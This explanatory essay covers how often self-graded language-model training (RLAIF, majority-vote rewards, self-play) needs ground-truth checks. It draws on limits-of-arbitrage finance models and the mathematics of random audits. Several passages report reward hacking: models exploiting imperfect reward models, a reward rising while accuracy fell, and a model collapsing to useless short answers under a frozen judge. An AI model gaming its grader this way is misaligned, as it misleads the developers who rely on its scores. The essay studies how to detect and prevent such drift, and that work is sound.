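# How Often Self-Graded AI Training Needs Ground-Truth Checks

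## Training loops that grade themselves, and where ground truth can enter

Self-graded training methods train an AI model on grades given by another model or by the model itself. Developers of language models use these methods widely because they are inexpensive and need few people. However, the grades can keep rising while the answers stay the same or get worse. The usual safeguard is to check the grades occasionally against ground truth, the fact that a grade should track. That fact has to be established by a source outside the training loop, such as running code, a proof checker, a measured outcome or a trusted expert. A practical question for anyone who trains a model this way is how expensive, rare or risky these checks can become before the grades stop tracking the truth. Economists have long studied a similar question about market prices.

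### How a grade changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and grading the results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F by switching a heater on or off. It receives a number, called the reward, which is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. After many rounds of nearly random switching, it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The rule that maps a situation to an action is called the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these terms to language models, where the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole written answer, and the policy is the model itself.

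A common method has the model answer the same question several times and compares the grades within the group. In the simplest version, an answer's advantage is its grade minus the group's average. Suppose that four of sixteen answers earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the four each have an advantage of 0.75 and the twelve each have an advantage of −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the four more likely and answers like the twelve less likely. If all sixteen earn the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For that reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only the problems that a model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The calculation is the same whether or not the grades are right, so a wrong grade changes the model as much as a right one.

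In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come indirectly from people. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, usually itself a language model, that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues describe, each answer gets a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if A leads by 2, it is about 88 percent. The reward model then grades answers that no person reads. It is a judge, meaning a model or rule that grades answers when nobody makes a ground-truth check. It rewards the standard it learned, which can differ from what its designers wanted. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model, and developers commonly add a penalty for moving too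 far from the model they started with.

### Three loops that supply their own grades

The simplest way to take people out of RLHF is to have a language model compare the answers, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential version from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from the list. The labelling model does not have to be stronger than the model it trains. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a labeller no larger than the model in training still improved it. The paper also tested a "direct" variant that dropped the reward model and took each grade straight from a language model. Lambert's rule of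 thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. This matters for checking because averaging many labels reduces noise but does not remove a bias they all share.

A model can also grade itself by counting how many of its answers to the same question agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that reward either this agreement or the model's confidence in its own output. If a model answers a sum sixteen times and gets 42 eleven times and 37 five times, majority voting gives each 42 a reward of 1 and each 37 a reward of 0. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version, in which the reward for an answer is the share of the group that agrees with it, here 0.69 for 42 and 0.31 for 37. Both of these self-consistency rewards push the model towards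 42, even if the correct answer is 37. They assume that answers which recur tend to be correct, which is reasonable only if the model is usually right on the questions at hand.

Self-play also removes the need for people to write the questions. One model, given different instructions for each role, acts as both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that answers them. In the version that Pu and colleagues study, the proposer writes a short program with an input, the solver predicts what the program will print, and both roles learn from the result. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. Other designs favor questions of medium difficulty. As described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), R-Zero gives its proposer a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeated questions, where p is the solver's success rate.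 The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. But R-Zero has no answer key, so it counts an answer as a success if it matches the solver's own majority answer. The same vote therefore determines both the estimated difficulty of a question and the estimated quality of an answer.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls its training loop self-referential because the model learns from data it has generated while getting better at generating it. A learned reward model did the grading. With one such reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python code, whether or not that was helpful.

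### Loops in which something outside settles the answer

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program. Lambert, who helped coin the name, recalls that it was nearly "RL with Ground Truth rewards". One of his examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The grading program extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on known inputs. The check rate, or the share of tasks or answers that receive a ground-truth check, is 100 percent in RLVR. It can be zero in RLAIF and majority voting.

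DeepMind's AlphaZero is the classic case of successful self-play. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. Within 24 hours it played all three at a superhuman level. Its learned judge was a network that estimated the expected result v of any position to guide the search for moves. At the end of every game, the rules scored the final position as a loss, a draw or a win (z = −1, 0 or +1), and training reduced the squared error (z − v)². Every game therefore provided an error-free check on the judge's estimates with little extra effort. Few activities have rules that make this possible. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that AlphaZero's generality covered three games, and that a network trained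 for shogi cannot play Go well.

Three language-model self-play systems also have an outside check: *Explorer-Zero* (2026) for tasks in software environments, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) for planning and allocation problems, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) for mathematical proofs. The table lists them with the loops above and three more that Yu and colleagues describe.

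| Self-play system | What settles the solver's answer |
|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | A learned reward model, plus a quality score from the starting model |
| R-Zero | A majority vote among the solver's own answers |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | A majority vote among the solver's own answers |
| SPICE | An answer taken from a source document |
| Absolute Zero | Running the code |
| *Explorer-Zero* | An executable check against a reference state |
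| *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* | Optimisation software such as Gurobi |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | The proof checker Lean 4 |

Self-play by itself, then, says little about whether a loop can drift. What matters is who or what holds the answer key.

### Ground truth comes in degrees

Proof checkers come closest to settling whether an answer is correct. Lean accepts a proof only if every step passes a small core program, the kernel. *Lean*, a set of slides by the system's chief architect, says that users need to trust only the kernel. But someone must first translate the theorem into Lean's language. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university course page, warns that if the translation is unfaithful, a flawless check certifies the wrong theorem. Similarly, optimisation software can find the true optimum of a formal model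 that does not match the problem described in words.

Unit tests are weaker because they check only a sample of inputs. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function at three inputs, 0, 1 and 10, so a program that stored just those three results would pass.

Expert opinion is weaker still, and how weak depends on the question. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends one careful annotator for objective features and several for subjective ones, since people will often disagree about the latter. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when people disagree a lot, an expert may score no better against the reference labels than someone labelling at random. Such a check takes an expert's time and provides almost no information. A clinical outcome such as five-year survival is a hard fact, but it takes five years to observe, and one patient's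 survival is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that people construct every ground truth through a chain of choices. They cite a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers labelled every species of unknown edibility "poisonous" without recording which ones those were. They also cite a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74 percent accuracy on 14 terrain types. A new version reached 92 percent after the researchers merged the types into 5. The point is fair, and it means that any measured accuracy depends on the choice of reference. But a reference outside the loop still differs from one inside it, because even a wrong mushroom label stays fixed during training, while a majority vote among the model's own answers changes as the model changes.

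### Four places where truth can enter

Ground truth can enter before the solver answers anything, through a data gate, which is a filter that decides which self-written tasks may enter training. Pu and colleagues run each proposed program twice and admit it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. The gate does not pass this output to the solver, which may still learn from self-consistency alone. The gate ensures that each admitted task has a definite right answer, which mattered more in their experiments than the choice of reward.

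The reward on answers is the more familiar place for ground truth to enter. RLVR checks every answer against ground truth, but a developer could check one in fifty and leave the rest to a judge.

A developer can also use the checks to train the judge. In the RLHF routine that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, people compare answers from the updated model, and the developer refines the reward model on the new comparisons. The developer does this repeatedly because the reward model learned from an older model's answers, and the newer model writes things the reward model has never graded. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) instead trains a model to judge its own solutions and rewards it when its verdict matches a reference label. One correction to the judge alters thousands of later grades, whether or not the correction is right.

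An audit compares the judge's grades with ground truth but doesn't feed the results back into training. Pu and colleagues audited the judge throughout runs in which the solver never learned from a true grade. As long as nobody trains on the audit, the model has no incentive to game it, but the audit also corrects nothing until somebody acts on the results.

Real systems mix these. R-Few (Yu et al.) uses a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 human-labelled examples, equal to 1 or 5 percent of a set of 232,000. It shows the proposer up to five at a time as examples for writing new questions, and also includes them in the solver's exercises.

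### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap measures how far a judge has drifted. It is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 answers and 60 of the 100 are correct, the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The gap equals the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. In the example, the judge might have passed 30 wrong answers and rejected no right ones, or passed 35 and rejected 5. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, a judge that passes 30 of each has a gap of zero but is useless. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good, and a growing gap is a better warning sign. Suppose the judge in the first example had passed 65 of 100 answers at the start of training, when 60 were also correct. The reward has since risen by 25 points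 and the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.30, but the model is no better. Detachment here means a gap that widens during training.

Pu and colleagues track nearly the same quantity, the self-consistency reward minus true accuracy. Rewards computed by programs can also diverge from accuracy. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training with only such rewards, reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The developer can read one half of the gap, the acceptance rate, from the training log, but needs ground-truth checks to measure the other half.

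### Cost, rarity and risk

Three properties of a check are easy to confuse. One is how much money, time or scarce expertise the check requires. The time ranges from a fraction of a second of computing for a unit test to years for a clinical outcome. He et al. expect human supervision to become prohibitively expensive as training grows, and reliable labels to become infeasible to obtain in fields where models match or surpass the experts.

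How rare checks are depends on both the check rate and the spacing between checks. A rate of 1 percent may mean checking every hundredth answer, or checking 1,000 answers in a row after 99,000 unchecked ones, and a model can change a great deal between checks. Checks that take a lot of money or labor tend to be rare, but a developer may also skip easy ones, or run demanding ones on every item because the stakes are high.

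A check still carries risks after someone has paid for it. It may be wrong, as with the mushrooms. It may do harm, since testing a model's medical advice by following it exposes a patient to that advice. Or it may have no effect, because nobody reads the audit or because false grades far outnumber the true ones. Yu and colleagues guard against this last problem by giving the scarce human examples extra weight in the solver's reward. Spending more on checks does not reduce disagreement about a disputed label.

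Ground-truth checks resemble arbitrage, the trading that pulls an asset's price back to its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth based on the payments it will make. An arbitrageur who sees an asset priced above that value sells it, which pushes the price down. The judge's grade corresponds to the price, ground truth to fundamental value, and the judge–truth gap to a mispricing. Noise traders, whose demand does not depend on fundamental value, correspond to grades that rest on agreement or taste alone. A mispricing can persist even when traders know about it if trading against it is costly or risky, and the comparison suggests that a known grading error can persist for the same reasons. The comparison fits badly in one respect, because a larger mispricing offers arbitrageurs more profit for correcting it, whereas a larger judge–truth gap brings no extra checks unless somebody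 has already decided to look for it.

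## Finance theory: why costly and risky arbitrage leaves prices wrong

Textbook arbitrage needs no money and carries no risk. A trader buys an asset where it is cheap, sells the same asset where it is expensive, and keeps the difference. If real arbitrage worked like this, a mispricing could not last, because anyone who noticed it would trade against it without limit. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that even the simplest real trade is riskier. In its example, two identical futures contracts on German government bonds trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit DM6,500 with the exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange there demands another DM5,000. The two prices will still meet when the contracts expire, so the wider gap makes the trade more attractive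 than before. But an arbitrageur who cannot raise the DM5,000 has to close the trade at a loss.

Most professional arbitrageurs also trade with other people's money. Their investors seldom understand the trades, so they judge the arbitrageur by results. A trade that has lost money so far looks like a mistake to them, even if it will pay more in the end. Shleifer and Vishny built a small model of how this affects prices.

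### Three dates and a limited fund

The model has a single unit of one asset, with fundamental value V. Arbitrageurs know V from the start. Noise traders learn it at date 3, and the price then equals V. At dates 1 and 2 the noise traders are too pessimistic. They spend V − S1 on the asset at date 1 and V − S2 at date 2, where S1 and S2 measure their error in money. If nobody else traded, the price of the single unit would be whatever they spent on it. The arbitrageurs add to that spending. They manage a fund of F1 at date 1 and put D1 of it into the asset, which gives a price of

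p1 = V − S1 + D1.

At date 2 the noise traders may come to their senses. The price then returns to V and the arbitrageurs take their profit. But with probability q the error deepens, so that S2 is larger than S1. The arbitrageurs then put everything they have left, F2, into the asset, because they know that it will be worth V at date 3:

p2 = V − S2 + F2.

The fund is too small to close the whole gap at either date, so the price at date 2 depends on how much money is left in it:

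F2 = F1 − *a*·D1·(1 − p2/p1).

The term in brackets is the fraction by which the price fell between the two dates, so D1·(1 − p2/p1) is the money the arbitrageurs lost. The number *a* measures how strongly their investors react to a loss. If *a* is 1, the fund shrinks by the amount it lost. If *a* is 2, investors withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost. If *a* is 0, somebody replaces all the money lost. The price p2 appears in both of the last two equations, so a lower price increases the loss, which shrinks the fund and lowers the price further.

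The investors are being reasonable when they leave after a loss, because they see only the loss and not its cause. It may come from chance, from noise traders becoming more mistaken, or from an arbitrageur with little skill, and only the last is a good reason to leave. The more arbitrageurs differ in skill, the more investors can learn from a loss about the one they hired, and the higher *a* will be.

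### A worked case

Shleifer and Vishny illustrate the model with V = 1, S1 = 0.3, S2 = 0.4, F1 = 0.2 and *a* = 1.2. If the arbitrageurs invest the whole fund at date 1, then D1 = F1 = 0.2, the first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and they own 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 of the asset. At date 2, the noise traders' error grows from 0.3 to 0.4. Substituting the equation for F2 into that for p2 gives p2 = (0.8 − 0.2*a*)/(1 − 0.222*a*). The table gives the results for *a* = 1.2 and four other values.

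| *a* | Fund at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Mispricing | Share of the asset that arbitrageurs hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.229 | 0.222 |
| 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |

When somebody replaces the losses (*a* = 0), the price falls by 0.1, the same amount by which the error grew, and the arbitrageurs buy more of the asset. At *a* = 2 the price falls by 0.18, and they sell a quarter of their holding at 28 percent below its value. At *a* = 3 the price falls by a third, and investor withdrawals triple the fund's loss from a third to the whole fund, leaving no money to correct the price. The asset then sells for what the noise traders alone would pay, even though its value never changed and the arbitrageurs were right about it throughout.

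Shleifer and Vishny prove that this pattern holds whenever *a* exceeds 1 and the arbitrageurs are fully invested. An increase in the error then makes them sell, and the price falls by more than that increase. They therefore do the least to correct prices when prices are furthest from value, which is when arbitrageurs in older models trade most aggressively.

Full investment at date 1 is an assumption, and not always the arbitrageurs' best choice. A dollar invested at a price of 0.9 becomes $1.11 by date 3. A dollar kept in cash is still worth a dollar if the price recovers at date 2, but becomes $1.31 by date 3 if the price first falls to 0.764 and the dollar is invested then. Holding some cash back is therefore more profitable when a further fall is likely enough. The article gives a break-even probability of about 0.35 for *a* = 1.2, and the same comparison gives about 0.29 for *a* = 2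 and 0.17 for *a* = 3. So the bottom row of the table describes arbitrageurs who thought a further fall unlikely but saw the price fall anyway. If the probability is 0.5 and *a* is 1.2, they keep about 13 percent of the fund in cash, which lowers the first price to 0.874 and raises the second to 0.777.

A high *a* is not harmful in every market. If prices recover gradually, a partial recovery earns arbitrageurs a profit, which attracts new money that speeds up the rest of the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny therefore limit their conclusion about *a* to extreme cases.

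Limited arbitrage is still better than none. Without the fund, the price at date 1 would have been 0.7 rather than 0.9. *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility* (Emmons and Schmid, 2002) rebuilt the model with a manager who is paid like a real hedge-fund manager, with a small yearly fee and a fifth of any gains. The manager reinvests this pay in the fund and never withdraws it. In one example, investors are so nervous that a 5 percent loss leaves the fund with only about 77 percent of its money. However nervous the investors are, arbitrage reduces both the mispricing and the volatility of prices, but it never removes the mispricing completely.

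### Noise that creates its own risk

The certainty of date 3 makes life easier for arbitrageurs, since they lose only if they cannot wait. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, studied a market that has no such date. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend r in every period. Anyone can create or redeem a unit of the safe asset at a price of 1, so its price never moves. The supply of the other asset is fixed, so its price can. Each trader buys when young and has to sell when old, to a new generation. A share μ of every generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next price by a random amount ρₜ with mean ρ* and variance σ². The price of the second asset works out as

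pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²),

where γ is traders' aversion to risk. The 1 is the fundamental value. The next term is the effect of today's mood, and the one after it is the effect of any lasting optimism or pessimism. The last term is the discount that buyers demand because they do not know what mood the next generation will be in. Suppose that r is 5 percent, half the traders are noise traders, γ is 1, σ is 0.1, and the noise traders are right on average. The discount is then 0.09. An asset that pays exactly the same as one worth 1, with the same certainty, sells for about 0.91 on average, and an ordinary change of mood moves it by another 0.05 either way.

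An arbitrageur in this market knows that the asset is worth 1 and can buy it for 0.91, but will have to sell it for whatever the next generation offers. Arbitrageurs buy little because they fear that the price will be even lower when they sell, so the price stays wrong and their fear remains reasonable. De Long and colleagues call the risk of this lower price noise-trader risk. It shrinks when arbitrageurs can wait longer to sell, and it matters only if noise traders' errors last at least about as long as arbitrageurs can wait.

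The article also covers whether noise traders would lose their money and disappear. Suppose a few newcomers in each generation copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. If noise traders are moderately optimistic on average, they lose ground to better-informed traders unless their share of traders exceeds a threshold. Above it, they make the asset so risky that informed traders keep away, and the noise traders collect the higher return for bearing that risk and win converts. If newcomers consider risk as well as return, the noise traders' influence fades.

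Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in their survey of the theory, *Limits of Arbitrage*, caution that the original result depends on short horizons and the lack of a final date. They report later work in which the mispricing vanishes even under those assumptions, for instance if prices cannot become negative or traders can borrow only a limited amount. They keep the broader point that unpredictable demand deters people from trading against an error.

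### Paying to find out what an asset is worth

The arbitrageurs in these models know the fundamental value without having to pay for it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that when traders must pay for information, prices cannot fully reflect it. If the price already reflected everything traders could learn, nobody would pay to learn it, because they could just look at the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reflect none of it, and the first trader to pay would profit. The market can settle only in between, at what the paper calls "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Some mispricing has to last, because the profit from trading on it pays for the research that keeps prices close to fundamental value.

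In their model, an asset's return has one part that a trader can observe at a cost c and another that nobody can foresee. Some traders pay. The others try to infer what those traders know from the price, but random changes in the supply of the asset make it hard to read. Traders switch between the two groups until neither is better off. As long as both groups exist, the share of the available information that the price does not convey is

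(e^(2kc) − 1)/n,

where k is traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of the observable part of the return divided by the variance of the unforeseeable part. If n is 1 and kc is 0.05, about 11 percent of the information is missing from the price. If the cost doubles, the missing share doubles too, to 22 percent. At a kc of about 0.35 nobody buys the information and the price conveys none of it.

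The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. More noise makes the price harder to read, which makes being informed worth more, so more traders pay for information. In this model, their trading exactly cancels the extra noise.

### Arbitrageurs who wait for one another

In the models so far, arbitrageurs leave prices wrong because they lack money, patience or information. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, found that correction can come late even when the arbitrageurs together have plenty of money. They assume that the price moves only once a certain fraction of arbitrageurs has traded against it, because other traders absorb anything less. Arbitrageurs discover the error one after another, and none knows how many found it earlier. Betting against the price also has a daily cost, such as the fee for borrowing the shares.

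Each arbitrageur waits because trading too early means paying that cost for a long time before the price corrects, though waiting too long means missing the profit. Suppose 1 percent of arbitrageurs discover an error each day, and the price corrects once 30 percent have traded. Enough of them know by day 30, but if each waits 40 days before trading, the price corrects on day 70. By then everyone whose trade is needed may know that the price is wrong, and may even know that the others know, but nobody can be sure when the others will trade.

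The delay grows with the daily cost, the spread between early and late discoverers, and the amount of selling or buying that the other traders can absorb. It shrinks as the mispricing grows, because a larger mispricing offers a larger profit. If the mispricing exceeds a certain size, the arbitrageurs act immediately.

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), informed traders stay invested in an overpriced asset while it keeps rising and plan to sell just before the price falls. A public news event can then bring the price down even if it contains little information, because everyone sees it at the same moment and can sell together.

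### The other costs

In their survey, Gromb and Vayanos sort the obstacles to arbitrage into four groups: risk, the cost of selling short, limits on borrowing, and limits on money from outside investors. Shleifer and Vishny model the last of these.

Arbitrageurs face the risk that an asset's value itself will change. In the survey's basic model, other investors suddenly want u more units of an asset, and its price rises above its expected payoff by ασ²(1 − ρ²)u. Here α is the arbitrageurs' aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the payoff, and ρ is its correlation with the payoff of a second, correctly priced asset that they can use as a hedge. The hedge removes 81 percent of the mispricing if the correlation is 0.9, and all of it if the second asset is a perfect substitute.

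To bet against an overpriced asset, an arbitrageur sells short, which means borrowing the asset, selling it and buying it back later. If borrowing costs c per unit, the asset can stay overpriced by up to c even when a perfect substitute exists, because a smaller error isn't worth correcting. This cost helped keep shares of the computer maker Palm overpriced for about two months in 2000.

Lenders limit borrowing by requiring a deposit that covers the worst possible loss. If two assets have the same payoff, and that payoff can differ from its average by at most ε, arbitrageurs can make the two prices equal only if their own wealth is at least 2|u|ε. With less than that, a riskless profit remains available. Losses then reduce their wealth further and can force them to sell, much as nervous investors force them to sell in the worked case.

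### From prices to grades

No published work seems to apply these models to self-graded training, so the comparison is an analogy. The closest work is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which treats reward models as setting prices and audits as a way to curb rent, meaning income collected without producing anything of value. Its experiments mostly use models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and it makes no causal claim about real economies.

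| In the market | In training |
|---|---|
| Price, p | The learned standard |
| Fundamental value, V | Ground truth |
| Noise traders' error, S | Pressure on the judge, meaning training's push towards answers that the judge overrates |
| Arbitrageurs' fund, F | The checking budget: money, expert time and computing |
| Investors' reaction to losses, *a* | The tendency to cut or ignore checks that make results look bad |

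A judge used in training usually scores too high, so the equivalent market has optimistic noise traders and arbitrageurs who sell. In the worked example, the mispricing is S minus the amount the arbitrageurs put in. It doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 if the error grows while the fund stays the same size, and it quadruples to 0.4 if the fund disappears. The judge–truth gap would behave the same way if every part of the comparison held, but some parts hold better than others.

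**Price and learned standard.** A trade both finds and corrects an error in a price, while a ground-truth check only finds an error in the learned standard. An error can also be corrected without being detected. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) trained a small model to write code, using rewards from a judge that learned from the results of running code. Refitting the judge on new results during training kept it useful, although an alarm meant to detect drift did not detect the error that the refitting was repairing. For training, then, F should include only checks whose results reach the judge or the reward.

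**Fundamental value and ground truth.** The arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model know V, the asset's fundamental value. Textbook arbitrageurs only compare prices with each other, and training can similarly compare a model's answers with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and the chance of no rain at 50 percent. A trader could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather. If the model changes its figures to 60 and 40, the trader's profit disappears, but the real chance of rain may still be 10 percent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. But it also found that its ArbitrageForecaster, which removes such inconsistencies, can improve consistency without improving accuracy.

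*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained models with a penalty for the profit a trader could make from inconsistencies in their probabilities, and a second term that tied those probabilities to the truth. For statements and their negations, the second term alone cut the median inconsistency from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the trader penalty cut it to 0.0015. The paper warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they give confident but degenerate answers. A self-consistency reward is the same kind of arbitrage, because it only compares a model's answers with one another.

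**Noise and pressure on the judge.** This part of the comparison understates the problem in training. Noise traders in the finance models make random errors that don't target the arbitrageurs' weak points, whereas training searches for whatever the judge overrates, so a deepening error should be expected. In the same code-writing experiment, when the judge was fitted once and then frozen, its reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The reward from running the code peaked at 0.617 and then collapsed to 0.063, as the model settled on useless answers about 17 tokens long. With the refitted judge, that reward was 0.397 at the end of the same 400 steps. This was a single run on one small computer, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

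The new investors who copy recent winners resemble self-graded training more closely, since training also reinforces whatever scored well. Under majority voting, a wrong answer becomes more common if it already leads the vote and less common if it trails. Noise traders similarly spread when their share is above a threshold and decline when it is below.

**Funds and checking budget.** In the market model, a dollar of arbitrage cancels a dollar of error. In training, checks and pressure have no common unit, and one corrected label may change thousands of later grades or none. The figures in the worked case therefore can't show how many checks a training run needs, and no one could calculate in advance an equivalent of a break point such as *a* = 3. If corrections spread widely, a small budget might correct much more error in training than in a market.

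**Withdrawals and ignored checks.** Investors pull out because they cannot tell bad luck from a bad arbitrageur. A manager who sees a disappointing check while the judge's reward is still rising has a similar problem. The model may have become worse, the checker may be wrong, or the checked tasks may have been unusually hard. Distrusting the check can be reasonable, as distrusting the arbitrageur was for the investors, but the result is just as bad if the check was right. OpenAI, by its own account, released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. This case shows that *a* can be above zero at an AI lab, but not how large it usually is.

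The argument about costly information applies only partly to self-graded training. A laboratory that bases its spending on checks on how much error they reveal will cut them back when they reveal little, and errors can then grow until checking looks worthwhile again. Some gap would therefore last even in a well-run laboratory. But the reassuring part of the result, that extra noise in a market leads traders to gather more information and so correct it, does not apply to an unreliable judge.

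### Three objections

Markets pay arbitrageurs to look for the largest errors, while a random check is as likely to land on a trivial answer as on a disastrous one. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by aiming some checks at the answers that the judge scores highest, or at those on which two judges disagree. But random checks also find errors that nobody suspected, and they give an unbiased estimate of the whole gap, which aimed checks do not. The profit motive also does not reliably lead arbitrageurs to correct large errors. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, it leads them to sell when the error is largest, and in Abreu and Brunnermeier's, it leads them to stay invested in a bubble that they could end by selling together. A salaried checker loses no money if an error grows after they report it.

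Shleifer and Vishny's model guarantees a date 3, when everyone learns the truth, but nothing guarantees one in training. Sometimes use reveals the truth, as when customers run the code and it fails. Bad advice whose effects take years to appear may never be exposed, or may be exposed only long after the developer has replaced the AI model. But the guarantee helps the arbitrageurs, and prices in Shleifer and Vishny's model go wrong despite it, so removing it would not correct them. Removing it brings the comparison closer to De Long and colleagues' market, where traders care about the next price because they have to sell at it. A developer who must release an AI model before the truth is known has a similar reason to care about the next score.

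The strongest objection is that a trainer doesn't depend on market incentives, because a company can simply order more checks. In the model's terms, the company can choose *a*, and can even make it negative by spending more when results disappoint. Shleifer and Vishny do not consider that case, but their equations cover it. At *a* = −3, the fund in the worked case grows to 0.24 and the price at date 2 is 0.84, compared with 0.60 at *a* = 3. So detachment in training depends on a policy that a company can set well, rather than being a market outcome that nobody controls.

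Someone in the company still has to order the checks, and the model's explanation of why investors withdraw also applies inside organisations. Shleifer and Vishny remark that a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability may close a losing position before the outcome is known. Similarly, the people who can order more checks may know less about the judge than the staff who run it, and they are often the ones whose results the checks would make worse. A laboratory that corrects its judge first may also report lower scores than rivals that have not, which resembles the daily cost of being early in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

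Funds can partly address this problem with a lock-up, a contract that stops investors from withdrawing their money, typically for one to three years. The equivalent in training would be a check rate that the laboratory sets before the run starts and cannot lower when the results disappoint. According to Shleifer and Vishny, lock-ups are uncommon because they can leave investors stuck with a bad manager. A laboratory that fixed its check rate in advance would similarly risk being stuck with a bad checker.

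## The mathematics of occasional checks: how many, and how far apart

A laboratory that fixes its check rate before a training run has to decide how many checks to make and whether to spread them evenly over the run or do them in batches. Simple mathematics helps with both choices. The calculations below on random checks, mixed rewards and spacing are illustrations rather than published results, except where a source is cited. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that a check always gives the right answer.

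### Correcting a judge with random checks

Suppose that a judge gives an answer the grade G, and that ground truth would give it the grade T. A developer checks a random share q of all answers. For each answer, z is 1 if the developer checked it and 0 if not, and the model receives the reward

G + (z/q)(T − G).

An unchecked answer keeps the judge's grade. A checked answer receives a correction larger than the error, to make up for similar errors that nobody checked. Suppose the judge gives a 1 to a wrong answer that deserves a 0. At a check rate of 10 percent, the reward is 1 nine times out of ten and 1 − 10 = −9 the other time, so it averages 0. At a check rate of 1 percent, the reward is 1 ninety-nine times out of a hundred and 1 − 100 = −99 the other time, which also averages 0. The corrected reward is right on average at any check rate above zero, however bad the judge is.

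The drawback is that the correction adds noise. At a check rate of q, the added variance is (1 − q)/q times the judge's mean squared error, which for grades of 0 and 1 is the share of answers the judge gets wrong. For a judge that is wrong on 30 percent of answers, the added variance is 2.7 at a check rate of 10 percent and 29.7 at 1 percent. True grades of 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so at a check rate of 1 percent the added variance is more than a hundred times that of the true grades.

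Averaging over many answers reduces this noise, and the amount that remains depends mostly on the number of checks. To reduce the standard error of the average reward to 0.01, the developer needs 2,700 checks at a check rate of 10 percent and 2,970 at 1 percent. The lower rate spreads the checks over 297,000 answers instead of 27,000. A rate of 1 percent may therefore be enough for a very long run but far too low for a short one.

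However, training updates the model after each small batch rather than averaging over the whole run. At a check rate of 1 percent, a group of sixteen answers contains no check 85 percent of the time, and when it does contain one, a reward of −99 can outweigh the other fifteen grades. A developer could cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but this brings back part of the judge's bias.

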